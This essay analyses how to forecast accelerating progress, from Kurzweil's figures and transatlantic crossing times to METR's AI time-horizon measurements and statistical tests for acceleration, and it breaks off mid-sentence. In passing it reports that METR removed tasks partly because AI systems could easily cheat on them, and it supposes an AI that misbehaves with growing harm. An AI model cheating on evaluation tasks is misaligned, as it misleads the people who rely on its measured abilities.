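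The essay's most striking figure is that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. This number follows if every decade counts at the pace it reaches at its end. The first decade then runs at 2 times the pace of 2000, the second at 4 times and the tenth at 1,024 times:

10 · (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 10 · 2,046 = 20,460 years

The same method reproduces two of Kurzweil's other figures. He predicts that a century of progress will take only 25 years, which matches 10 · 2 + 10 · 4 + 5 · 8 = 100. In a talk summarised in Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, he predicts as much change in the next 90 years as in the last 10,000. Counting each of those nine decades at the pace reached by its end gives 10,220 years of progress.

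But the pace reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade, so this method counts too much. With opening values, the sum is 10 · (1 + 2 + … + 512) = 10,230 years, which is too little. If the pace rises continuously, it is 2^(t/10) after t years, and the total over the century is the area under that curve:

(10 / ln 2) · (2^10 − 1) = 14.43 · 1,023 ≈ 14,800 years

The result, 14,800 years, is 28% less than 20,460. A century of progress would take 30 years instead of 25. Neither correction weakens Kurzweil's argument much, because 14,800 years is still far more than 100.

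The result is much more sensitive to the doubling period. If the pace doubles every 12 years instead of every 10, the continuous total drops from 14,800 years to about 5,600. If it doubles every 20 years, the total is about 900. A forecaster would have to know the doubling period very precisely to predict a century's progress even roughly. The doubling period matters much less over the first decade, which brings 14 years of progress if the pace doubles every 10 years and 12 if it doubles every 20.

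According to the Long Now summary, Kurzweil also recommended, as a rule of thumb, studying the last 20 years when thinking about the next 10. If the pace doubles every decade, the last 10 years brought 7.2 years of progress at today's pace, the last 20 brought 10.8, and the next 10 will bring 14.4. The rule therefore comes closer than looking back only 10 years, but its forecast is still a quarter too low.

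*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, raises an objection based on the past. It works back from 20,000 years to the same growth of 7% a year, then notes that at that rate humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. The arithmetic is right, because when a pace has always doubled every decade, each new decade adds as much as all the earlier decades combined.

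Kurzweil could reply that the ten-year doubling period applies only to recent times, since the essay describes the acceleration itself as getting faster. Earlier doublings would then have taken longer, and earlier progress would count for more. But the objection also applies to the 20th century alone. If the pace doubled every decade, half of that century's progress came in its last ten years. Whether that is plausible depends on what counts as progress. Princeton CITP reasonably complains that Kurzweil's meaning is unclear, and without a unit of progress, nobody can check whether the pace doubled.

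Computing does have a unit, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from the 20th century and found that this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil fitted the data with the formula

10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

in which the number of doublings per year grows by a factor of 3.4 each century. The doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and about four months in 2100. This is superexponential growth, but the formula has a finite value for every year, however distant.

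Kurzweil says that growth rates will remain finite. The "Singularity" in the book's title is a period of change so fast that it transforms human life, not a date on which a formula becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues say that many people now use the word in this looser sense for any very rapid advance in AI.

One passage in the 2005 book nevertheless looks like a halving rule. Kurzweil writes that the world will make another 20 years of progress in 14 years, by 2014, and then the same again in only seven. Someone who keeps halving gets 3.5 years for the next step, then 1.75, and reaches a singularity in 2028. With a pace that doubles every decade, the first two steps are about as long, but the later ones shrink much more slowly:

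| 20 years of progress | If the time keeps halving | If the pace doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1st time | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| 2nd | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| 3rd | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 4th | 1.75 years | 3.4 years |
| 5th | 10.5 months | 2.8 years |
| 10th | 10 days | 1.4 years |
| 15th | about 8 hours | 11 months |

In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book, Bess follows the first reading for 15 steps. The last step fits all the technological change of the 20th century into about eight hours. Bess calls this absurd and blames exponential growth. The result is absurd, but it comes from halving the time at every step. If the pace grows exponentially, as Kurzweil claims, the 15th step takes more than a thousand times as long as that.

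## How the choice of scale changes the forecast

Whether the pace of progress seems to have changed can depend on the unit a forecaster uses to measure it. For example, a laundry's shirt-folding robot might spoil one shirt in 10 at first, one in 20 a year later, then one in 40, then one in 80.

| Year | Shirts per failure | Doublings that year | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 90% |
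| 1 | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 40 | 1 | 97.5% |
| 3 | 80 | 1 | 98.75% |

The number of shirts per failure rises by 10, 20 and 40, so it accelerates. In doublings, the pace is constant. The success rate rises by 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points, so it slows down as it nears its ceiling of 100%. A constant-pace forecast with a one-year window gives three different results for year 4:

| Scale | Gain in year 3 | Forecast shirts per failure | Forecast success rate |
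|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts per failure | 40 | 120 | 99.17% |
| Doublings | 1 | 160 | 99.38% |
| Success rate | 1.25 points | infinite | 100% |

Progress slows down when measured by success rate, but a constant-pace forecast ignores the slowdown. This scale therefore gives the most optimistic forecast, a robot that never fails. Extending the forecast by another year would give an impossible success rate of 101.25%.

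Time-scaled forecasts also depend on the scale. The robot took two years to go from 10 shirts per failure to 40, and then about 10 months to gain another 30, so q is 0.4 in shirts per failure. In doublings, q is 1. Percentage points give no usable q, because the first five points took a year and, if the failure rate keeps halving, the robot will never gain the next five in full.

There is a simple test for whether acceleration survives the change to logarithms. If A is the quantity, A′ its pace and A″ its acceleration, then the acceleration of log A is

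A″/A − (A′/A)²

If the running club's pace rises by a fixed amount each year, the second term outweighs the first, so its doubling time gets longer.

### Chess ratings and time horizons

The robot's problem also arises with real chess programs. They are usually measured by Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a player's strength. Strength is defined so that a player of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and becomes ten times as strong every year. Its rating rises by 400 points a year, its odds of winning go from 1 to 10 to 100, and its win rate goes from 50% to 91% to 99%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that some papers contrast chess with other fields because chess programs improve "only" linearly. Their ratings have risen roughly linearly, but their odds of winning have grown exponentially.

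The time horizon has a similar relation to the error rate. If a task consists of independent steps and an AI system fails at each with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for a system that fails at 1% of them, and about 138 if the failure rate is 0.5%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) use this relation in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* to show that the same progress can approach a ceiling on one measure and grow without limit on another. They imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible between checks, so the most she can gain is the removal of all of them. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, and keeps benefiting as the error rate falls.

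Changing the scale of a forecast doesn't change the ranking of the systems or the date on which one of them reaches a given level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that a singularity remains after taking logarithms, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. However, the logarithm of a quantity that grows superexponentially need not grow superexponentially itself.

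### Hanson's fractional-progress method

The choice of scale is harder to notice when the forecaster asks people how far along their field is. In his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson proposed asking experts how far their field had come in 20 years, as a fraction of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. He also asked whether they had noticed any acceleration. At a steady pace, an answer of 5% means the whole distance takes 20/0.05 = 400 years, of which 380 remain, while an answer of 10% means 180 years remain.

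Hanson's estimate for probability-related AI was 5–10%, without noticeable acceleration, and several colleagues agreed. Later answers ranged from under 0.5% for human-understandable explanation to 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said constraint satisfaction had passed human level 20 years earlier. At a constant pace, even the 20% answer, given in 2013, implies that language processing would reach human level only in 2093. That already looks far too late, because AI systems can now carry out a week of software work from written instructions.

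*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), by the research group AI Impacts, applied the method to Hanson's sample of about 15 experts and to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The group assumed that progress continues at the average rate each person reported and that AI reaches human level when the median subfield does.

| Respondents | Number | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
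|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample, at least 20 years in the field | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. In Hanson's sample, four of the nine people who answered the question said the same. AI Impacts therefore warns that the forecast dates may be too late. Experienced researchers gave longer forecasts, which AI Impacts suggests may be because most of the progress is recent or because newcomers overrate what they have seen.

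A savings account shows how much the first explanation could account for. It starts with $1,000, grows by 10% a year and has a target of $1 million. After 48 years it holds about $100,000. In dollars, it has covered about a tenth of the distance, and at its average yearly gain so far it would need another 440 years. Extending the average gain of the last 20 years gives a forecast of 211 years, and using only the last five gives 119. The correct answer is 24 years, because the account is two thirds of the way there on a logarithmic scale. It has completed two of the three tenfold increases it needs, and each takes about 24 years.

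"Fraction of the way" can mean either the 10% or the 67%, and Hanson didn't specify which in his question. Dividing 20 years by the experts' answer is sound if they thought in equal steps of effort, but it gives a date that is much too late if they thought of abilities as the account holder thinks of dollars.

The growth of computing power is a reason to doubt the longest forecast. If the computing power available to researchers grew a thousandfold in the 20 years the experts had in mind, 372 more years of the same growth would multiply it by about 10^56. An expert who says that the field has covered 5% of the distance probably doesn't mean that the rest requires that much growth. Someone could defend the forecast by arguing that ideas, not computing power, limit progress in AI. But the forecast would then depend on ideas arriving at a steady rate, which the survey didn't ask about.

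### Steamships and the first transatlantic flight

Even with exact measurements, a forecaster may not be able to tell which scale is right until it is too late to help. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, discusses how far the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was ahead of the trend set by steamships. Ship crossings after 1919 show that steamships had been improving linearly, so they would have needed 500 years to match the aeroplane. To a forecaster at the time, who didn't have the later record, progress could have looked exponential, and the gap would have seemed much smaller. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*, which uses record speeds, puts the gap at 351 years.

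A few crossing times show the ambiguity. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833 – 1952*, the Great Western took 15.5 days in 1838 and the Mauretania 4.5 days in 1907. The Mauretania's speed was about 26 knots, and the aeroplane of 1919 flew at 106. A forecaster in 1907 could have extended the trend between the two ships in three ways:

| What stays constant | Ships match the aeroplane in | Forecast crossing time for 1952 |
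|---|---|---|
| Days saved per year | 1928 | less than zero |
| Percentage gain in speed per year | 1985 | 2.0 days |
| Knots gained per year | 2206 | 3.1 days |

The first row is impossible because it implies a negative crossing time. The other two forecasts are over two centuries apart, and the data available in 1907 hardly helps to choose between them. For 1865, a constant gain in knots implies a crossing of 7.9 days, and a constant percentage gain implies 9.6 days. Real ships of the 1860s fell between the two, taking 8 to 9 days.

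In 1952 the liner United States set a record of 3.5 days. That was closer to the linear forecast for speed, though still slower than forecast. By then the liner record was of little use for forecasting travel times, because aeroplanes were already crossing in 16 to 17 hours.

### Choosing a scale

One remedy is to choose a scale on which past progress was steady, as METR does when it counts time horizons in doublings. On that scale there is no past acceleration to explain, and new acceleration is easier to notice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also uses the logarithm of the time horizon.

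But there is always a scale on which past progress was perfectly steady, because anyone can label each level of a rising series with the date the series first reached it. A steady past is therefore weak evidence unless the scale is simple and also fits data not used to choose it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* limits the choice by normally allowing only straight lines and exponentials. When the choice is unclear, the researchers lean towards an exponential, and they usually recognise a faster trend only at its third data point. These habits are sensible, but they still depend on judgement.

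Using an index such as the ECI also requires assuming that equal index points are equal gains. Ho and colleagues suggest making the points easier to interpret by comparing them with familiar models. On their original scale, before Epoch AI rescaled it, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 points a year, or about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump". Under their conversion formula, the same 0.55 points correspond to a time horizon 7.6 times as long. Over three years at that pace, the gain is 1.65 points, 1.6 jumps or a time horizon 440 times as long, and readers will probably find some of these more dramatic than others.

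The benchmark scores can't establish that every point on the index represents the same amount of progress, because stretching the upper end of the scale and adjusting the curve that links capability to scores would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Suppose the step from 150 to 160 represents one and a half times as much progress as the step from 140 to 150. If each step takes a year, the index shows a constant pace even though progress sped up by half.

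Forecasters can avoid some of this by measuring an outcome that people care about. Someone who only wants to beat human players at chess has little use for further progress because, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, any budget smartphone can already defeat a world champion. Measuring the outcome can also reverse the direction of a trend. If each year an AI system misbehaves half as often but each incident does three times as much harm, the error rate halves annually while the expected harm grows by 50%.

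Money is a common choice of outcome. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses the revenue of leading AI companies, which looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart. But revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, or 1.7, 2.2 and 3 doublings a year. Todd attributes the change largely to Anthropic, whose revenue grew about 10-fold a year and made up a rising share of the total, while OpenAI's grew 3- to 4-fold.

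Such a total can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises. If one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 10 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Revenue also measures value only if price follows value, and Todd acknowledges that the two can diverge.

### Years of earlier progress

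Forecasters can also convert a gain into the time it would have taken at the earlier pace, as Kurzweil did for the 21st century. In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier pace, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the invention put the measure 95 years ahead of the trend.

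The result is the same in knots or kilometres per hour, and it allows comparisons between fields with different units. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, uses this approach for batteries, robotics, spacecraft and other physical technology together, asking how many years of progress these fields would make per calendar year once AI did all their intellectual work. A year of progress here means a year at the human-driven pace of the last 20 years or so. People who expect a fast takeoff think centuries of progress could take months or even days, while sceptics expect little change from the old pace.

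Companies' safety rules also depend on the choice of baseline. Google DeepMind's threshold, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A time horizon that keeps doubling every four months would always meet that description if progress is measured in hours, but never if it is measured in doublings. The paper recommends determining a baseline trend first. It proposes a common threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, so that three months bring at least as much progress as 15 months did before.

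The conversion still depends on the shape of that trend, and so do forecasts. AI Impacts (2015) found that the steamship Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. For a forecast, suppose the price of a battery has just fallen from $111 to $100 in a year, and the next year brings as much progress as ten years at the earlier pace. The battery will cost $35 if that pace is a fall of 10% a year, but its price will drop below zero if the pace is a fall of $11 a year.

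## Telling acceleration from noise

The running club can count its members exactly, so the doubling in its pace was real. Measurements of AI progress are estimates, and an error in one of them can look like a change of pace. Suppose an index truly stands at 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years, but the second value is measured as 17. Progress then seems to speed up from 7 points a year to 13. The index will reach 40 in the fourth year if its true pace holds, but a constant-pace forecast gives 43, and a forecast that adds the same acceleration again gives 49.

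### What it costs to extend the acceleration

The middle reading was off by 3 points, which put the constant-pace forecast off by 3 and the other one off by 9. The error grows because each rule multiplies the readings before adding them up. For three equally spaced readings y₁, y₂ and y₃, the rules are:

| What the forecaster extends | Forecast | Error variance from noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
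| The last value | y₃ | s² | s |
| The last change | 2y₃ − y₂ | 5s² | 2.2s |
| The last acceleration | 3y₃ − 3y₂ + y₁ | 19s² | 4.4s |

Here each reading has an independent random error with variance s², so s is the typical size of one error. Multiplying a reading by 3 multiplies its error variance by 9, and the variances of independent errors add up. A forecast that extends the acceleration therefore has an error variance of 9s² + 9s² + s² = 19s².

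If the pace really rises by c every period, a constant-pace forecast is too low by c on average, while a forecast that extends the acceleration is right on average. The expected squared error is c² + 5s² for the constant-pace forecast and 19s² for the one that extends the acceleration. Extending the acceleration is therefore better only if c² is greater than 14s², or c is greater than about 3.7s.

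### Adding only part of the acceleration

A forecaster can also add a share w of the measured acceleration to the constant-pace forecast:

2y₃ − y₂ + w(y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) = (2 + w)y₃ − (1 + 2w)y₂ + w·y₁

Squaring the three multipliers and adding them gives a noise variance of (5 + 8w + 6w²)s². The forecast also leaves out a share 1 − w of the true acceleration, so the expected squared error is

(1 − w)²c² + (5 + 8w + 6w²)s²

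This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w)c² + (8 + 12w)s² = 0

Solving for w gives the best share:

w = (c² − 4s²) / (c² + 6s²)

| True acceleration c | 0 | s | 2s | 3s | 4s | 6s | 10s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best share w | −67% | −43% | 0% | 33% | 55% | 76% | 91% |

The best share is negative when c is below 2s. An unusually high last reading inflates both the last change and the measured acceleration, so subtracting some of the acceleration cancels part of the error. When c is zero, the best share is −2/3, which gives exactly the forecast from a straight line fitted through all three readings. So if the acceleration is small compared with the noise, the forecaster should use a longer window.

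The formula requires the true acceleration, which nobody knows. Using the measured acceleration makes the share too large, because noise typically produces a measured acceleration of 2.4s even when the pace is constant. The correct share in that case is −67%, but entering 2.4s gives about 15%.

### Three yearly readings of the time horizon

A time horizon that doubles every seven months gains 1.71 doublings a year, and one that doubles every four months gains 3. If the pace rose from the first rate to the second between one year and the next, c is 1.29 doublings.

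As for s, METR says that the error bars on its time horizons have usually been about a factor of 2 in each direction. That is one doubling either way, and because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, s is about 0.5. The revised intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 imply almost the same value. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies 0.9. A middle value of 0.6 gives

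w = (1.65 − 1.44) / (1.65 + 2.16) = 0.06

With three yearly readings, the forecaster should therefore add only 6% of the acceleration. This raises the forecast horizon by about 5%, whereas adding all of it would multiply the forecast by 2.4. The result depends heavily on the size of the errors:

| Error per reading, in doublings | Best share | Typical error at constant pace | Typical error with full acceleration |
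|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 6% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | −24% | 2.4 | 3.9 |

These figures favour the acceleration forecast because they are based on the pace rising by another 1.29 doublings next year. If the pace rose once and then stayed level, as when the running club opened its second training evening, the constant-pace forecast has no systematic error and the acceleration forecast is 1.29 doublings too high.

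### More readings help, but not against shared errors

More data can make the acceleration much clearer, especially if it covers a longer period. The table shows the typical error when a forecaster fits a quadratic, a curve with constant acceleration, to equally spaced readings. The last column is for readings with an error of 0.6 doublings each.

| Readings | Period | Error in the yearly acceleration | In doublings |
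|---|---|---|---|
| 3, yearly | 2 years | 2.4s | 1.5 |
| 9, quarterly | 2 years | 1.8s | 1.1 |
| 5, yearly | 4 years | 0.53s | 0.32 |
| 17, quarterly | 4 years | 0.36s | 0.22 |

Adding two yearly readings, which extends the record from two years to four, reduces the error in the estimated acceleration by almost four fifths, while tripling the number of readings within the original two years reduces it by only a quarter. But the longer record helps this much only if the acceleration was steady throughout. A rise of 1.29 doublings a year can't have been steady for all four years, because the pace four years ago would have been negative.

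The table also assumes that errors are independent. METR tests every AI system on the same tasks, so a mistake about those tasks affects all the readings. Some shared mistakes don't affect the doubling time. If every horizon is ten times too long, for example, only the date on which the horizon reaches a given length changes, by 3.3 doublings, or slightly less than two years at the seven-month pace.

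Mistakes that affect only part of the scale are more serious because they can create a false acceleration. The lengths of METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the longest tasks really take people half as long as METR assumes, the total gain falls from 13 doublings to 12, which hardly changes the long-run trend. But if the error affects only the latest reading, the last year's gain falls from 3 doublings to 2, and most of the acceleration of 1.29 disappears. METR considers the long-run doubling time robust, but passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because nobody has timed people on most of the longer tasks.

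Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an irregularity of this kind in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relation from the data instead and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A steadily improving series of systems would pass quickly through the easy stretch and then seem to slow down. Testing more systems on these tasks would show the same pattern.

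METR's published horizons seem largely unaffected by this problem. After rescaling, they are almost identical to the ability scores in Nguyen and Fithian's model, probably because METR's formula uses each system's results across the whole range of tasks. However, Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches.

Agreement with other benchmarks is weaker evidence if they share the same faults. A critic of METR, writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that they do, because many of their task lengths are guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models for all of them.

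### METR's trend and its revisions

The series began with the March 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues. Besides the seven-month doubling time, it reported signs of a faster trend from 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this.

By August there was somewhat more evidence. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt thought progress in 2025 was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

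In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty or AI systems could easily cheat. The doubling times changed as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR gives them:

| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
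| AI systems measured | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR kept the old estimates for systems from before 2023. The doubling time since 2023 is about a fifth shorter on the new tasks, so the pace is about a quarter faster. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Opus 4.5 was 5.7 doublings ahead of the original GPT-4 on the old tasks and 6.5 ahead on the new ones, though neither system had changed.

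The choice of tasks also affects whether the recent speed-up is clearly larger than the noise. The interval for the trend since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days on the original tasks but not on the new ones. METR believes the new set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The intervals show how much the result might vary with a different sample of similar tasks, so they don't cover a change in the kind of task.

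### When the tasks become too easy

In February 2026, METR began to run out of tasks that were hard enough. To estimate a system's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved most of the longest tasks at least once, and no task was longer than 30 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 therefore depended more on the formula than earlier estimates had.

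In a March note, METR (2026) tested how much this mattered. In one test, it changed the record so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. The formula gives failures on very easy tasks a probability near zero, so a few of them make the fitted curve slope more gently. Removing them makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

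Other reasonable formulas reduced recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did well on a handful of machine learning tasks among them. That is a fall of 0.74 doublings, more than the typical error of 0.6 in the earlier calculation. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

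According to the same note, about 80% of the estimated task lengths are within a factor of 4 of the true length. When a measurement is this noisy, the highest values are usually too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. That inflates the horizons of the best systems most. METR's rough correction is a cut of about 30%, or half a doubling, but METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 60% cut is 1.3 doublings. If it applied to the latest yearly reading but not the one before, a four-month doubling time would become seven months.

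The record has so few readings and so much noise that very different curves fit it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, fitted a constant doubling time, two kinds of acceleration and an S-curve about equally well. With a constant doubling time, the average forecast for reaching a horizon of 125 years is July 2032. With acceleration, it is December 2029 or June 2030, depending on the formula. The analyst also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely changed the date assumed at the outset.

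A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of these curves would probably fit the early years badly. When the analyst added the older systems, the curves still scored about the same, although it was hard to fit any single smooth curve to a visible bend in the record.

The reported doubling time for the second set of tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026, was about 3.6 months. This is close to the pace of 2025, so it gives no sign of further acceleration during 2026. But yearly measurements with errors of 0.6 doublings could easily have missed a moderate acceleration.

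Longer tasks solve the ceiling problem, but they make it harder to compare new measurements with old ones. If a system's measured horizon were 50% longer on the new tasks than on the old ones, joining the two records without a correction would overstate progress by 0.58 doublings. Testing some systems on both sets, as METR did in January, shows how large this jump is.

The new tests also include work that requires judgement, such as designing an evaluation for METR's researchers. Newsroom America reports that newer models are "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show that the models improved, but the distance between the grades isn't measured, so forecasters can't use them to calculate the pace of progress or tell whether it is speeding up.

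### How much the human times matter

Later that month, another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), estimated how uncertainty in the times people need for METR's tasks affects the horizons and doubling times. METR treats these task times as exactly known, although some come from only one or two people and others are guesses.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For a doubling time of four months, that is at most 12 days, far less than the three-month difference between doubling times of four and seven months. The horizons were less certain. Including people's failed attempts made them 28–47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times could stay almost the same because multiplying every horizon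 by the same factor changes their level but not their pace of growth.

METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. More skilled people would finish the hard tasks sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are. Recent progress would then be faster than METR's figures show. The overestimated task lengths in METR's March note have the opposite effect, and nobody can say which bias is larger without more data.

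Outsiders can run such checks because METR publishes much of its data. They can check less of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also draws on Anthropic's internal scores, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Testing for a break in the trend

A forecaster who suspects that the pace changed at a certain date can fit one straight line to the whole record and then two separate lines, one for each side of that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce. If R₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line, R₂ the sum with two, and n the number of readings, the usual measure is

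F = ((R₁ − R₂) / 2) / (R₂ / (n − 4))

The 2 is the number of extra values the second line needs, and the 4 is the total for both lines. Suppose there are 14 readings and adding the second line halves the sum of squared errors from 10 to 5. F is then (5/2)/(5/10) = 5. With independent, normally distributed errors and no real break, F would exceed 4.1 only 5% of the time, so an F of 5 counts as evidence of a change.

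That threshold applies only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who tries many dates and reports the best one will often find a break in pure noise. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their readings, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. To avoid this problem, the forecaster can choose the date from outside information, use a stricter threshold that allows for the search, or test the result on new data.

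Choosing where a trend starts raises the same problem. METR's doubling time on the new tasks is 131 days for systems since 2023 and 89 days for systems since 2024. Anyone who looks at both figures and quotes only the shorter one has in effect searched for a break in the trend.

In April 2026, Epoch AI used two safeguards against mistaking noise for acceleration. One was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each extra value a curve needs. Adding a bend to a straight line requires two extra values, the date of the bend and the new slope. To outweigh the penalty, the bend must reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 26% with 20 readings, or at least 37% with 10.

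The other safeguard was to judge eight kinds of curve by their forecasts. The analysts fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured its errors on later readings, then added one more reading and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to focus on errors over the next six months. On three of four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, curves that allowed for a speed-up forecast better than a straight line. Several of these curves did about equally well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it covered only about a year before the suspected change.

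This is better evidence than a good fit to past data. But the analysts chose the eight curves in 2026, when the speed-up was already well known, so the later readings weren't entirely new to them. Only readings that appear after the analysis avoid this problem.

Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases made progress look faster. A related problem affects any record of the best result so far, because the highest of several noisy readings is usually too high. If four equally capable systems appear instead of one, each with an independent error of 0.6 doublings, the highest reading is on average about 0.6 doublings too high. A year in which releases became more frequent could therefore show a false speed-up.

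### Testing for "jolts"

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban proposes that AI capabilities show a "jolt", meaning that their acceleration is itself increasing (the third derivative of capability is positive). The proposed method for detecting a jolt is to smooth a series, estimate its derivatives and look for lasting periods in which the third is above zero.

Orban tested this detector on artificial series with exponential, S-shaped and jolting growth. It detected 95% of the jolts when noise was low and 85% when noise was high, with false alarms in 5% and 15% of the series without jolts. Orban leaves testing on measurements of real AI systems to future work because suitable long-term records don't yet exist.

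Even with a good detection rate, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If one in ten series contains a jolt and the noise is high, 100 series will produce about 8.5 correct alarms and 13.5 false ones.

A positive third derivative is also too weak a criterion to identify superexponential growth, although Orban defines the term that way. An ordinary exponential curve, e^(kt), has the third derivative k³e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is. A quantity that doubles every year would therefore count as jolting, even though its doubling time never changes.

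Another of the paper's formulas, which may be more useful, multiplies the third derivative by the level and divides by the product of the first two derivatives. The result is always 1 for an exponential and 3 for a hyperbola such as 1/(T − t), which reaches infinity at date T. A result that stays above 1 would be better evidence of superexponential growth than a positive third derivative.

But noise would be a greater problem for a third difference than for acceleration. A third difference needs four readings, and the resulting forecast for the next value is 4y₄ − 6y₃ + 4y₂ − y₁. Its error variance is (16 + 36 + 16 + 1)s² = 69s², compared with 19s² for extending the acceleration and 5s² for a constant pace. If s, the error in each reading, is 0.6 doublings, the typical forecast error from noise alone would be 5 doublings, or a factor of about 30.

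## Why the pace rose and whether the cause will last

How a forecaster should extend an acceleration depends on its cause, even when the acceleration has been measured exactly. Perhaps 50 of the 100 people who joined the running club in its third year came from a rival club that had just closed. That was a one-time gain, so the forecast for next year is 50 new members. If the pace rose because of the second training evening instead, the treasurer's forecast of 100 is right. The secretary has a reason to expect ever shorter waits only if members recruit their friends, so that each gain helps to bring about the next.

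A one-off gain, like the runners from the rival club, raises the level, and then the old pace returns. A lasting increase in inputs supports a constant-pace forecast at the new pace. Progress that speeds up further progress can support a time-scaled forecast. Suppose the time horizon of AI systems used to double every seven months, and the latest doubling took four:

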